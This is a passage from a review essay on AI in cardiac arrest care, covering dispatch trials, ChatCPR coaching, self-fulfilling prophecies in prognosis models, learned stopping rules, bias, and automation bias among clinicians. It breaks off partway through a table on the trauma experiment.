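No one has repeated the Copenhagen trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven developed models and tested them on past data, none of it from an independent source. Two more evaluated existing systems on past calls. In one of these, software in Sweden recognised 86% of cardiac arrests, in a median of 72 seconds compared with 94 for dispatchers. Only two studies were randomised trials, the one in Copenhagen and a Swedish one called MADLAD.

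In the MADLAD trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied a different decision, the one dispatchers face when several patients are waiting and one ambulance becomes free. All the patients were adults whom a nurse had already judged to need an ambulance, but not urgently. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about cardiac arrest, though it does show how dispatchers use advice on live calls.

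The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen, and the software calculated a risk score for each from the nurse's notes and facts such as age and type of complaint. In a randomly chosen half of the situations, it marked the patient with the highest score, and in the other half it kept the scores hidden. In both cases, the dispatcher consulted the nurses and made the final choice.

Spangler and colleagues judged the choices using the National Early Warning Score, which combines measurements such as pulse, temperature and breathing rate into one number. They counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score when staff later took these measurements, or if the patients' scores tied.

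| | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without advice | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with advice | 68.3% |
| Following the advice every time (estimate) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers without advice did only seven points better than chance, which shows how hard it is to judge patients by telephone. Advice added another six points. Unlike the Copenhagen alerts, it clearly changed what dispatchers did. They chose the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9% of situations with the advice and 54.0% without it. The advice must therefore have changed the choice in at least a quarter of situations. Since the share of correct choices rose by only six points, many of those changes made no difference by this measure or replaced a correct choice with a wrong one.

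The software also marked its recommendations as high or low confidence. High-confidence recommendations were correct more often (78.5% of cases, compared with 67.4%), but the dispatchers followed both kinds almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Showing people how certain a prediction is may not be enough to make them use that information.

The improvement is uncertain. The odds ratio for a correct choice was 1.28, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63, so the result only just reached statistical significance (P = .047). The researchers filled in some patients' missing measurements with a method that involves random numbers, and they report that a different set of random numbers can make the result non-significant. They also stopped at 1,245 of the 1,500 situations they had planned to include, because the trial had to go into a doctoral thesis.

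Some dispatchers may have undermined the randomisation too. The group with advice had 660 situations, against 585 in the group without. Spangler and colleagues suspect that dispatchers who got no advice sometimes ran the comparison again in the hope of getting some. To prevent this, the software was meant to give the same patients the same assignment, but a dispatcher could avoid this by adding another patient. Spangler and colleagues excluded 350 comparisons in which no ambulance left before the next comparison of the same patients, and 200 of these had begun in the group without advice. They found no imbalance in the patients' characteristics, but Lee and colleagues still rate the trial's risk of bias as high and have "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial.

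If the Swedish dispatchers did try again, they wanted the software's opinion, in contrast to Copenhagen. There are several likely reasons. The Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they had a decision to make, while the Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation. Following the Swedish advice required no extra resources, because one ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. The advice was also right far more often. Because the trials differ in all these ways, we can't tell from them which difference mattered most.

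The advice may also have saved time. With it, the chosen patient's ambulance left a median of 96 seconds after the comparison, versus 202 seconds without it. Spangler and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and repeated attempts to get advice could have affected it. The difference is minor for a patient who has already waited half an hour, but it would be large in a cardiac arrest.

### Coaching bystanders: simulations and recordings

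Once a dispatcher recognises an arrest, the caller needs instructions, which language models can give in conversation. The team behind ChatCPR, the coaching system mentioned earlier, first tested six general-purpose models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on invented emergencies. UC San Diego reports that the models covered 90% of the basic steps on average, such as where to press and how fast, and 70% of the more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The researchers then built ChatCPR to correct these failures, and it scored 100% on both lists in the same scenarios. They had adapted the system to this test, so the score alone is weak evidence of how well it works.

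The comparison with 12 recorded emergency calls is more informative, because the developers had set these calls aside:

| Steps covered | Dispatchers | ChatCPR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85% | 100% |
| Advanced | 63% | 99% |

John Ayers, one of the study's leaders, writes in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* that the comparison was blind. ChatCPR's only failure was asking about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order on one call. Dispatchers did worst relative to ChatCPR on checking the patient's condition, on the depth and rate of compressions, and on sending someone for a defibrillator.

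These results show that the software applies the guidelines consistently, which people under stress don't always do, but they don't show that a bystander would perform better CPR. The callers on the recordings were answering a human dispatcher, so nobody tried to follow ChatCPR's instructions or could tell it they hadn't understood. A frightened person may also do better with three short commands than with a complete set of instructions, even though the short version would score lower on the checklist.

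The recordings are also a poor test of recognition, because the researchers chose calls on which dispatchers had given CPR instructions. This left out the hardest calls, where the dispatcher never realised that the heart had stopped. Of the calls with a confirmed arrest in Copenhagen, dispatchers recognised more than 90% but gave CPR instructions on fewer than two-thirds. Software might help to close that gap, but only a live trial could show whether it does. In a first trial, people could follow either ChatCPR or a dispatcher while pressing on a manikin that records each compression. The UC San Diego researchers call for testing in real emergencies, with human oversight.

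### Would better dispatch save more lives?

Neither of the dispatch trials was large enough to show whether software saves lives, and recent trials of other measures are a reason not to assume it does. In the HeartRunner trial, dispatchers alerted trained volunteers near the patient. European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports that more patients received CPR and defibrillation from bystanders, but that 30-day survival did not improve significantly. In November 2026, UA.News' *Training did not improve cardiac arrest survival* summarised a STAT report on a randomised US trial that trained dispatchers, ambulance crews and potential bystanders. Survival did not improve in that trial either, though its researchers think an effect may take longer to appear.

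These trials mean that even a clear change in what staff do is not proof that more patients survive. Faster recognition may still improve survival, but a modest effect is hard to detect when so few patients survive.

The response can also fail after a dispatcher recognises the arrest. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, reports that dispatchers in the Copenhagen region alerted volunteers in only 57% of eligible cases. An alert about the arrest would not solve this problem. For routine steps such as alerting volunteers, a call centre can let the software act instead of advising. Fredman and Byrsell, in *From manual routines to life-saving automation*, describe how SOS Alarm has automated repetitive dispatch tasks, partly to reduce staff workload. Nobody can then forget the step, but the software's mistakes also take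 effect without anyone approving them, so automation suits actions that do little harm when they are unnecessary.

### What defibrillators show about delegating a decision

Automated defibrillators have worked in this way for decades. The Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* dates the first one for public use to 1985. If the device's analysis rules out a shock, the user of an ordinary public model cannot give one. Ignored advice is rarely a problem, because most bystanders have no opinion of their own about the heart rhythm and the machine lets them do something they otherwise couldn't.

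There is good evidence for training volunteers to use defibrillators. The Public Access Defibrillation Trial (2004) randomised places in North America, such as shopping centres and apartment buildings, to have volunteers trained in CPR alone or in both CPR and defibrillator use. Of the patients whose hearts stopped, 15 of 107 survived to leave hospital in the CPR-only group, compared with 30 of 128 in the group with defibrillators.

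In hospitals, where staff can often read the rhythm themselves, the same kind of device did not have the same success. Chan, Krumholz and colleagues (2010), in *Automated External Defibrillators and Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied 11,695 patients at 204 US hospitals:

| Patients | Survived, automated device used | Survived, not used | Adjusted rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.3% | 19.3% | 0.85 |
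| Shockable rhythm | 38.4% | 39.8% | 1.00 |
| Non-shockable rhythm | 10.4% | 15.4% | 0.74 |

A rate ratio below 1 means that patients were less likely to survive when staff used the device. More than four in five patients had a rhythm that a shock cannot treat. The device could not help these patients, but staff still had to stop compressions while it analysed the rhythm. This pause is a plausible cause of the lower survival. However, the study was not randomised, so the wards that used automated devices may have differed in other ways, such as how experienced their staff were or how quickly they noticed an arrest.

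Even a rhythm analysis that is always correct can therefore do harm if it delays treatment. Staff who can read a rhythm can shorten the pause by using a manual defibrillator. The model described earlier, which reads the rhythm during compressions, would remove the pause but lead to some missed or unnecessary shocks. To learn whether this trade-off is worthwhile, researchers would need to compare the survival of patients treated with the model and with existing devices, not just the accuracy of each.

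## Does AI trained on past resuscitations repeat their biases?

Survival is a better test of a decision aid than accuracy, but the survival figures in old records also depend on when staff stopped treatment. Developers who train software on those records can't fully separate patients who had no chance from patients whose doctors thought they had none. The problem is worst in intensive care, where most deaths after cardiac arrest follow a decision to limit or withdraw treatment. It also affects rules for stopping CPR, and it can make the software's errors harm some patients more than others.

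### How a past decision becomes a training label

Developers train a prediction model on records of earlier patients. Each record contains facts that staff knew at the time, such as age and heart rhythm, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict. In models that predict recovery after cardiac arrest, the label is usually whether the patient woke up or survived. If doctors withdrew life support, the label partly reflects their decision.

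Suppose that 100 comatose patients look alike on paper, and that 20 of them would wake if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw life support from 90 of them, in effect at random, and all 90 die. Of the 10 whose treatment continues, two wake and eight die. A model trained on these records would estimate a 98% chance of death for the next such patient, although the chance with continued treatment is 80%.

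A hospital that trusts the model then withdraws life support from all of the next 100 patients, and all of them die. The predicted death rate looks right, if slightly low, and it will rise to 100% if the developers update the model with the new data. With continued treatment, only 80 would have died. The old practice already led to 18 avoidable deaths, and using the model adds two more. Those two patients would have survived under the old practice, and their survival might have made someone doubt the forecast.

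This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that helps to cause the outcome it predicts and so appears correct. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, explain why doctors and researchers get so little useful feedback from such cases:

| Prognosis | What staff do | What happens if the prognosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Continue treatment | The patient does not recover, and staff see the mistake |
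| Poor | Withdraw life support | The patient dies as predicted, and nobody sees the mistake |

Correct poor prognoses also become uninformative, because nobody can tell them from the wrong ones. The direct test would be to keep treating patients with a poor prognosis and count how many recover. But if the prognosis is right, some of them may survive in a condition they would have found unacceptable. Mertens and colleagues accept that withdrawing life support can be highly reasonable, and conclude that good patient care can prevent researchers from checking the prediction.

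*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2022), a review by De-Arteaga and Elmer, identifies four ways in which machine learning can create or strengthen self-fulfilling prophecies. A model can learn doctors' mistaken beliefs if the data leave out their treatment decisions. Doctors' pessimism and the model's predictions can then reinforce each other. A model can also introduce a new error by wrongly predicting a poor outcome. Finally, medical progress can make old labels misleading, because a patient who had no chance ten years ago may have one today.

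In the invented example, the developers could have avoided the mistake by looking only at the ten patients whose treatment continued. Two of those ten woke, which gives the correct figure of 20%. This method works only because the doctors chose the ten at random.

In practice, doctors decide whether to continue life support based on prognosis. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have a bad brain scan, and 5 of them would wake if treatment continued, compared with 15 of the other 50. Doctors withdraw life support from everyone with a bad scan and from 40 of the others. Of the ten who continue, three wake. A model trained on those ten would predict a 30% chance of recovery for everybody, which is three times too high for patients with a bad scan. Researchers could not detect the error from the records, because nobody with a bad scan continued treatment.

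### How many of these patients might have recovered?

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many real patients died with some chance of recovery. They studied 2,391 patients who arrived comatose at one US hospital between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 were brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 (59.8%) died after withdrawal of life support, organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers
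counted organ failure and repeat arrests as uncertain outcomes because doctors may have held back treatments such as kidney replacement therapy.

A panel of 38 specialists from several countries reviewed the 1,431 cases, with at least three of them on each. They saw the brain scans and recordings of brain activity, could ask questions, and then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued:

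| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert | Every expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

These figures are expert opinions, so the 63.8% is not the share of deaths that were avoidable. A patient with a 1% chance would most probably still have died. The "at least one expert" column also depends on panel size, because adding experts makes it more likely that at least one will be hopeful.

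Other features of the study could have made the experts too pessimistic. They knew that the patients had died, and their experience came from a field where people rarely discover that a poor prognosis was wrong. As a check, Elmer and colleagues mixed in 30 patients who had recovered and concealed the outcome. No expert gave any of these patients a 25% or lower chance of recovery. But the experts saw information up to the day of discharge, which must have made these cases easier to judge than the ones in dispute.

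The timing of the decisions is also concerning. A quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the arrest, and half came within 76 hours. Among the patients who recovered, half took more than 47 hours to wake and a quarter took more than 91. These patients were less severely ill on average, so their timetable may not apply to the rest. Still, some doctors withdrew life support at a stage when most of the patients who would recover had not yet woken.

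These decisions may still have been right. A family may reasonably refuse weeks of intensive care for a small chance of a recovery that the patient might not have valued. But a developer who then records that the patient could not have recovered is training the model on a false label.

### How a model can stay accurate while harming patients

Hospitals can check a model's accuracy after they start using it, but van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that good results don't guarantee safety. They consider two kinds of accuracy. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients, measured by the area under the curve. Calibration is how closely the predicted chances match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% chance of recovery do recover.

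Suppose a hospital has been giving full treatment to everyone. It then adopts a model and reserves full treatment for patients with a predicted chance of recovery above 30%. The figures are invented:

| | Predicted chance | Recovered before the model | Recovered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 patients) | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Group B (100 patients) | 20% | 20 | 1 |
| Area under the curve | | 0.66 | 0.82 |

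Nineteen fewer people recover, but the model's discrimination improves because the wider gap between the groups makes patients easier to rank correctly. A hospital that monitored only the area under the curve would conclude that the model had improved.

In symbols, let *X* be the fact that separates the two groups, let *Y* = 1 mean recovery, and let *f*(*X*) be the predicted chance. The new policy treats a patient only if *f*(*X*) is above a threshold λ. Write P₀ for probabilities under the old policy and P₁ for probabilities under the new one. The model harms group *x* if

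P₁(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*) < P₀(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*),

and it is self-fulfilling, in van Amsterdam and colleagues' sense, if the area under the curve stays the same or rises. Their theorem is that both can be true at once. If treatment helps both groups and the new policy gives it only to the group with the better prognosis, the area under the curve cannot fall.

Checking calibration would have exposed the harm in this example, because the model predicted 20 recoveries in group B and only one happened. But a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes. If it is calibrated before deployment, *f*(*x*) equals P₀(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*), and if it is still calibrated afterwards, *f*(*x*) also equals P₁(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*). The two probabilities are then equal in every group, so either the treatment decisions stayed the same or they changed only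 where treatment made no difference.

That is not reassuring if the old practice was bad. In the first example, the model predicts 98% mortality among 100 comatose patients and the hospital observes 100%. Calibration remains almost perfect, yet 20 people who could have woken die. This example falls outside the proof, which assumes that the old policy treated everyone or no one. The proof also assumes only two groups of patients, in unchanged proportions. Real hospitals are more complicated, but a simple counterexample is enough to show that an accurate model isn't necessarily safe.

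Software can become less accurate because it is helping patients. If it identifies ward patients who are likely to have a cardiac arrest and staff prevent some of the arrests, many of its predictions will turn out wrong. Withdrawing the software for that reason would be a mistake.

van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure what happens to patients, ideally by giving the model to a random selection of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the others. Such a trial would have caught the harm to group B. It would be less informative about the 100 comatose patients, because it compares the model with current practice. If both lead to withdrawal far too early, the trial will find little difference between them.

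### Can researchers correct the labels?

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, tested how much the treatment of unknown outcomes matters. They used records of 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had died after withdrawal of life support, together with estimates from the same 38-member panel. They then trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the patients who had died after withdrawal. Six of the ten are shown here:

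| Method for patients who died after withdrawal | Area under the curve, known outcomes | Share of these patients given a 1% chance or less |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, but give similar treated patients more weight | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar treated patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
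| Use all the experts' estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

The models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes. Among patients who died after life support was withdrawn, the share given less than a 1% chance of recovery ranged from almost none to half, depending on the method. Doctors often use that 1% threshold when they consider withdrawing life support. For 323 of these patients, about one in five, at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%.

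Some of this spread arises because Schoeffer and colleagues entered each expert's answer as the top of its range. For example, "over 1% and up to 5%" became 5%. This makes the expert-based models' predictions more optimistic. But the figures for the four methods in the table that don't use experts still range from 23.4% to 52.0%. The models also rank patients differently. In 74 cases, one model placed a patient's chances in the bottom third and another placed them in the top third.

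Each method depends on an assumption that nobody can fully check. Biomedical researchers very often assume that every decision to withdraw treatment was correct, which makes little sense if the aim is to improve those decisions. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* that a model trained on labels based on this assumption largely learns when doctors used to withdraw treatment.

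A more sophisticated method is weighting. If doctors continued treatment for only one in five patients of a certain kind, weighting counts each patient who continued five times, to also represent the four whose outcomes are missing. This corrects the result if doctors sometimes continue treatment for every kind of patient and the records contain everything that influenced them. Neither condition held in this data. Some patients' signs of a poor prognosis were so clear that doctors almost never continued treatment, and the records left out what families had told the staff. Weighting cannot correct the result for the invented patients with bad scans, because none of them continued treatment.

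Expert opinion can fill such gaps, but it takes a lot of time to collect, and the panel spent 1,032 hours on its reviews. Elmer and colleagues doubt that developers should average the experts' estimates, because two experts may disagree about how recovery works. They suggest using the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates as a range.

Shen and colleagues propose measuring a model's accuracy on patients whose outcome is known and its agreement with the experts on the rest. In their data on 2,497 patients, models that were similarly good at telling the known outcomes apart gave quite different probabilities for the uncertain cases. Training their own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known cases. Developers therefore have to decide which to favor, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show what they decided. Since the experts may be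 wrong, closer agreement with them is not necessarily an improvement.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Giving them no weight would leave those patients out, with the drawbacks already described. The paper's more promising idea is to look for patients whom staff treated despite a poor prediction. Their outcomes provide the missing feedback, although these patients may be unusual in other ways, such as being younger or having families who insisted on treatment.

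De-Arteaga and Elmer have since argued, with Schoeffer, that better statistics cannot solve the problem and that developers should instead predict something observable that would still help doctors decide. Software might, for instance, report how many similar patients continued treatment for at least a week and how many of those woke. If no similar patient has ever continued that long, doctors and families should know. Telling them so would be more honest than giving a figure of 1%. A hospital could build such a tool from its existing records.

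Hospitals can also produce better data by waiting longer before they withdraw life support. Some studies have standardised prognosis and delayed withdrawal for this reason, but Elmer and colleagues note that early withdrawal against recommendations remains common. Data from countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support can also help, though doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

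### How many survivors would learned stopping rules miss?

CPR records have the same problem on a scale of minutes. If a team stops after 12 minutes, the record shows a death, even if another 10 minutes of CPR would have restarted the heart.

In *Development and validation of a prehospital termination of resuscitation (TOR) rule*, Kajino, Daya and colleagues (2024) used general-purpose AI software to derive a stopping rule from Japan's national registry. They trained it on 149,425 patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 153,374 from the next two years. The software ranked 11 facts by their influence on the outcome, and the researchers turned the top four into a checklist. The checklist recommends stopping if circulation has not returned, no ambulance crew witnessed the arrest, the patient is over 68 and the heart is in asystole.

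In the test data, 80,198 patients met all four criteria. Of these, 58 were alive a month later with good brain function, or about one in 1,400. The rule would have missed these 58 patients, who made up 1.0% of all patients who recovered this well. The universal rule would have missed 4.1%, or roughly 240 patients.

The improvement is large, but a rule that exempts everyone aged 68 or younger probably also leads to more futile resuscitation attempts. The count of 58 leaves out people who survived with severe brain damage. The rule is short enough to fit on a card, so people can apply it without AI.

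Age is the criterion most likely to carry over a human bias. Ambulance staff and doctors elsewhere admit to trying harder for younger patients. If Japanese hospital doctors do the same, some older patients in the registry died because doctors stopped sooner, and the software counted those deaths as evidence that age makes survival unlikely. The rule would then give ambulance crews a formal reason to stop sooner on older patients. The reported results don't show how much of age's influence on the rule comes from shorter attempts.

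*Termination of resuscitation rules for in-hospital cardiac arrest* (2025) used a computer to try every combination of six facts, 53,864 possible rules in all, rather than machine learning. The researchers used 9,863 Danish patients to find the rules, then checked them on 12,781 patients in Sweden and 1,308 in Norway. The best rule recommends stopping if nobody witnessed the arrest, the patient was not on a monitor, the first rhythm was asystole and CPR has lasted at least ten minutes. It recommended stopping in 110 of every 1,000 arrests and wrongly predicted death in 6 per 1,000 cases.

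Age was one of the six facts, but the best rule doesn't use it, which makes the rule easier to defend than the Japanese checklist, at least for arrests in hospital. The ten-minute criterion is more suspect. Half of all the attempts, successful or not, ended within 13 minutes, so the registries contain limited evidence about what longer attempts would have achieved. The rule performed similarly in all three countries, but that would also happen if Scandinavian teams stopped resuscitation at about the same point.

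### Do the errors fall equally on different patients?

A rule can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. The following figures are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would survive with continued CPR | 100 | 50 |
| Rule recommends stopping | 600 | 700 |
| Would have survived, but rule recommends stopping | 6 | 7 |
| Share of recommendations to stop that are wrong | 1% | 1% |
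| Share of potential survivors lost | 6% | 14% |

Under this rule, a potential survivor in group B is more than twice as likely to be abandoned as one in group A, but a developer who reported only the share of wrong recommendations could still call the rule fair. This gap can arise without prejudice if group B more often has a heart rhythm with a poor outlook, as women do. Developers should publish the share of potential survivors abandoned in each group, which seems more important than the share of wrong recommendations because the decision can't be reversed.

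In emergency calls, language is the clearest known difficulty. According to Lee and colleagues, a later analysis of the Copenhagen software found that the arrests it missed often involved a language barrier, a misleading description of the symptoms or a caller who said the patient was breathing normally. The software recognised 84.5% of arrests overall, but an average can hide a large gap between groups of callers. If it recognised 87% of arrests for nine callers in ten and only 60% for the remaining tenth, the overall figure would still be about 84%.

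This finding suggests that alerts will help least on some of the calls where dispatchers most need help. It doesn't show that the software is more biased than dispatchers, who also struggle to understand callers who speak their language poorly.

Part of the difficulty arises when software turns speech into text. In one study that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the best of three speech systems got wrong, left out or added 42 words for every 100 spoken (a word error rate of 42%). In another, on simulated French emergency calls, a general-purpose system had an error rate of 35.8%, while one trained on such calls had a rate of 16.1%. If training on emergency calls helps that much, training on a caller's accent or dialect probably helps too. The reviewed studies did not report enough about callers' languages and backgrounds to measure this.

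The evidence on bias between women and men is more reassuring. The Copenhagen software left the small gap between them in the old recordings about the same. In the data from Elmer and colleagues, the outcome was uncertain for similar shares of women (60%) and men (59%). Patients with an uncertain outcome were older than those who recovered, with a median age of 62 compared with 58. A model trained on this hospital's records may therefore be less reliable for older patients.

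The same study could not test this for race, because the hospital did not record race reliably. A model could disadvantage either White or Black patients. In the US registry, White patients received more early DNAR orders than Black patients did. If staff held back other treatment because of those orders, more of the White patients' deaths would result from decisions to limit treatment, and a model would underestimate their chances of survival. If Black patients received worse care for other reasons, a model would correctly predict that fewer of them survive, and doctors who withheld treatment because of that prediction would disadvantage them further.

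Developers cannot stop a model from repeating racial bias just by removing race from the data, because the hospital, the patient's address and illnesses such as kidney failure carry some of the same information. A model may also need these facts to predict well, so removing everything associated with race could make it less accurate for everyone.

Researchers can test language models more directly. To detect bias, they have to keep the emergency the same and change only the patient, as in the experiments on doctors. A doctor would soon recognise a repeated case, but a model can answer each version afresh. Researchers would need several answers to each version to allow for chance, and should try indirect clues such as a name or neighbourhood as well as stating the patient's sex or race. One study in the review by Lee and colleagues instead compared the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini with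 those of paramedics on written scenarios. The model agreed with the paramedics in 76.5% of cases, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous. This tells us little about bias, because a model that agrees with paramedics will also share any prejudice they have in common.

### What happens when a model moves to another hospital?

A model can also perform poorly across a whole hospital if the patients or treatments there differ from those in its training data. Researchers at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore tested a model that predicts brain recovery, built on data from 46,918 Japanese patients, on 243 patients in Vietnam. Technology Networks' *AI Tools Help Predict Patient Outcomes in Resource-Limited Settings* reports that the original model correctly distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The researchers raised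 this to about 80% with transfer learning, which takes a model trained on a large dataset and adjusts it with a small amount of local data.

Both figures are rough because there were so few patients. Academic Jobs, a careers website, gives the adapted model's area under the curve as 0.807, with a confidence interval from 0.626 to 0.948, so its true performance could be anything from modest to excellent. The same site reports that adaptation raised the area under the curve in Singapore only from 0.945 to 0.955. A model can therefore work well in another country without much adaptation, but a hospital can't know whether it will until it has tested the model on its own patients.

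*Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* found a similar pattern when researchers used UK models in Vietnamese hospitals. The unmodified models performed worst, and those adapted through transfer learning performed best. Even with transfer learning, the area under the curve was only between 0.663 and 0.727, so adaptation doesn't always make a model perform well.

One reason for such failures is that a patient's chances depend on the treatment available. *Comparing outcomes of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest patients with initial shockable rhythm* compared Osaka with Singapore. Among patients whose circulation had not returned before they reached hospital, 10% in Osaka recovered with good brain function, against 2.8% in Singapore. To allow for differences between the patients, the researchers trained a model on the Osaka patients and applied it to those in Singapore. Singapore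 patients whose circulation had not returned still did worse than the model predicted, whereas those whose circulation had returned did slightly better.

A possible explanation is access to extracorporeal CPR, in which a machine pumps and oxygenates the blood outside the body while doctors treat the cause of the arrest. If that is right, a model trained in Singapore and used in Osaka could advise doctors to give up on patients whom extracorporeal CPR might save. The same could happen at a hospital that bought the equipment but kept its old model.

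Local data cannot fully solve this problem, because a model adapted to a hospital also learns the results of that hospital's shortages and early withdrawals of treatment. In Vietnam, the adapted model's predictions may be better partly because it has learned which patients die for lack of intensive care. If a hospital later improves its care, developers will need data from new survivors to retrain the model, and there will be fewer survivors if doctors have been stopping treatment based on its predictions.

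## Do clinicians follow wrong advice in an emergency?

The Copenhagen dispatchers often disregarded correct alerts, but people who work with machines can also make the opposite mistake and follow wrong advice. Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary.

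In a timed experiment on the care of injured children, wrong advice rarely led clinicians to abandon a correct decision, perhaps because they had usually decided before the advice appeared. Researchers have found more harm where doctors saw the advice first or could not check it quickly, and many predictions about cardiac arrest are hard to check.

### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is following wrong advice. Suppose a team has given CPR for 15 minutes when software estimates the patient's chance of survival at below 1%. The patient has started to gasp, which is a hopeful sign, but the team leader trusts the estimate and stops CPR.

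An error of omission occurs when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a caller might report that a man has collapsed and is "breathing strangely". The call-taker would normally suspect a cardiac arrest, but the software shows no alert, so the call-taker moves on to the next routine question.

Omissions are harder to find afterwards than wrong advice, which the system logs. To find an omission, someone has to notice that an alert should have appeared and didn't.

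### How researchers measure reliance on advice

A doctor who receives wrong advice and then makes the wrong decision might have made the same mistake alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To tell whether the advice changed anything, researchers also need to know what the person thought before seeing it:

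| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | What the advice did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Probably caused an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Did not cause the error, but may have reinforced it |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Probably corrected an error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Nothing, though it could have helped |

The clearest sign of automation bias is a correct first judgement that someone reverses after wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical studies in which this happened at rates of 6 to 11%, and a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical decision 26% more likely. If doctors made 20 wrong decisions in 100 without advice, they would make about 25 with wrong advice.

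When the judgement is a number, researchers can calculate how far the person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts a patient's chance of survival at 20%, the software shows 5%, and the doctor settles on 10%, the weight is (10 − 20) ÷ (5 − 20), or about 0.67. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people give outside advice an average weight of about 0.3, while family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk averaged 0.54. The weight measures how much the advice influenced a decision, which can help or harm depending on whether the advice is better than the first estimate.

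### The trauma resuscitation experiment

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians from six US health systems, all but one of them doctors, to make decisions about severely injured children. In trauma care, "resuscitation" means stabilising an injured patient, who may not be in cardiac arrest. As in cardiac arrest, a team leader decides quickly from incomplete information.

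Each participant worked through 12 online cases based on real patients. A recorded voice gave the ambulance report and then the examination findings, which took about 90 seconds on average. Participants then had 30 more seconds, shown on a countdown clock, to decide whether to give the child a blood transfusion and whether neurosurgery was necessary. Mastrianni and colleagues chose cases in which at least one of these decisions was borderline. They discarded one participant's decisions because of technical problems, which left 816 decisions, 24 from each of 34 people.

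Participants had no aid in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation on each decision, but only after the voice had finished. The researchers set 75% of the recommendations to be correct, so each participant was due to receive nine correct and three incorrect ones. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

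| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations, against no aid | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone, against no aid | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Information and recommendations together improved decisions, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. Information alone did not clearly help. However, the confidence interval in the last row, which compares the two conditions, includes 1, so the experiment does not establish that adding recommendations improved decisions more than information alone.

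Another reason for caution is that accuracy differed before any recommendation appeared. Participants who were due to receive a recommendation were right in 64% of the answers they settled on before seeing it. With information alone, 55% of answers settled on in the same period were right, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of this gap arises because the 64% leaves out people who later corrected a mistake, but including them lowers it only to about 61%. The recommendations cannot have caused the rest of the gap, which may be due to chance.

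Wrong recommendations applied to 102 decisions. In 31 of these, the participant had already answered and moved on to the next case before the advice appeared. The other 71 show what happened when people saw it:

| What the participant did | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decided before the advice and kept that answer | 29 | 26 |
| Changed the answer after the advice | 1 | 2 |
| Decided for the first time after the advice | 6 | 6 |

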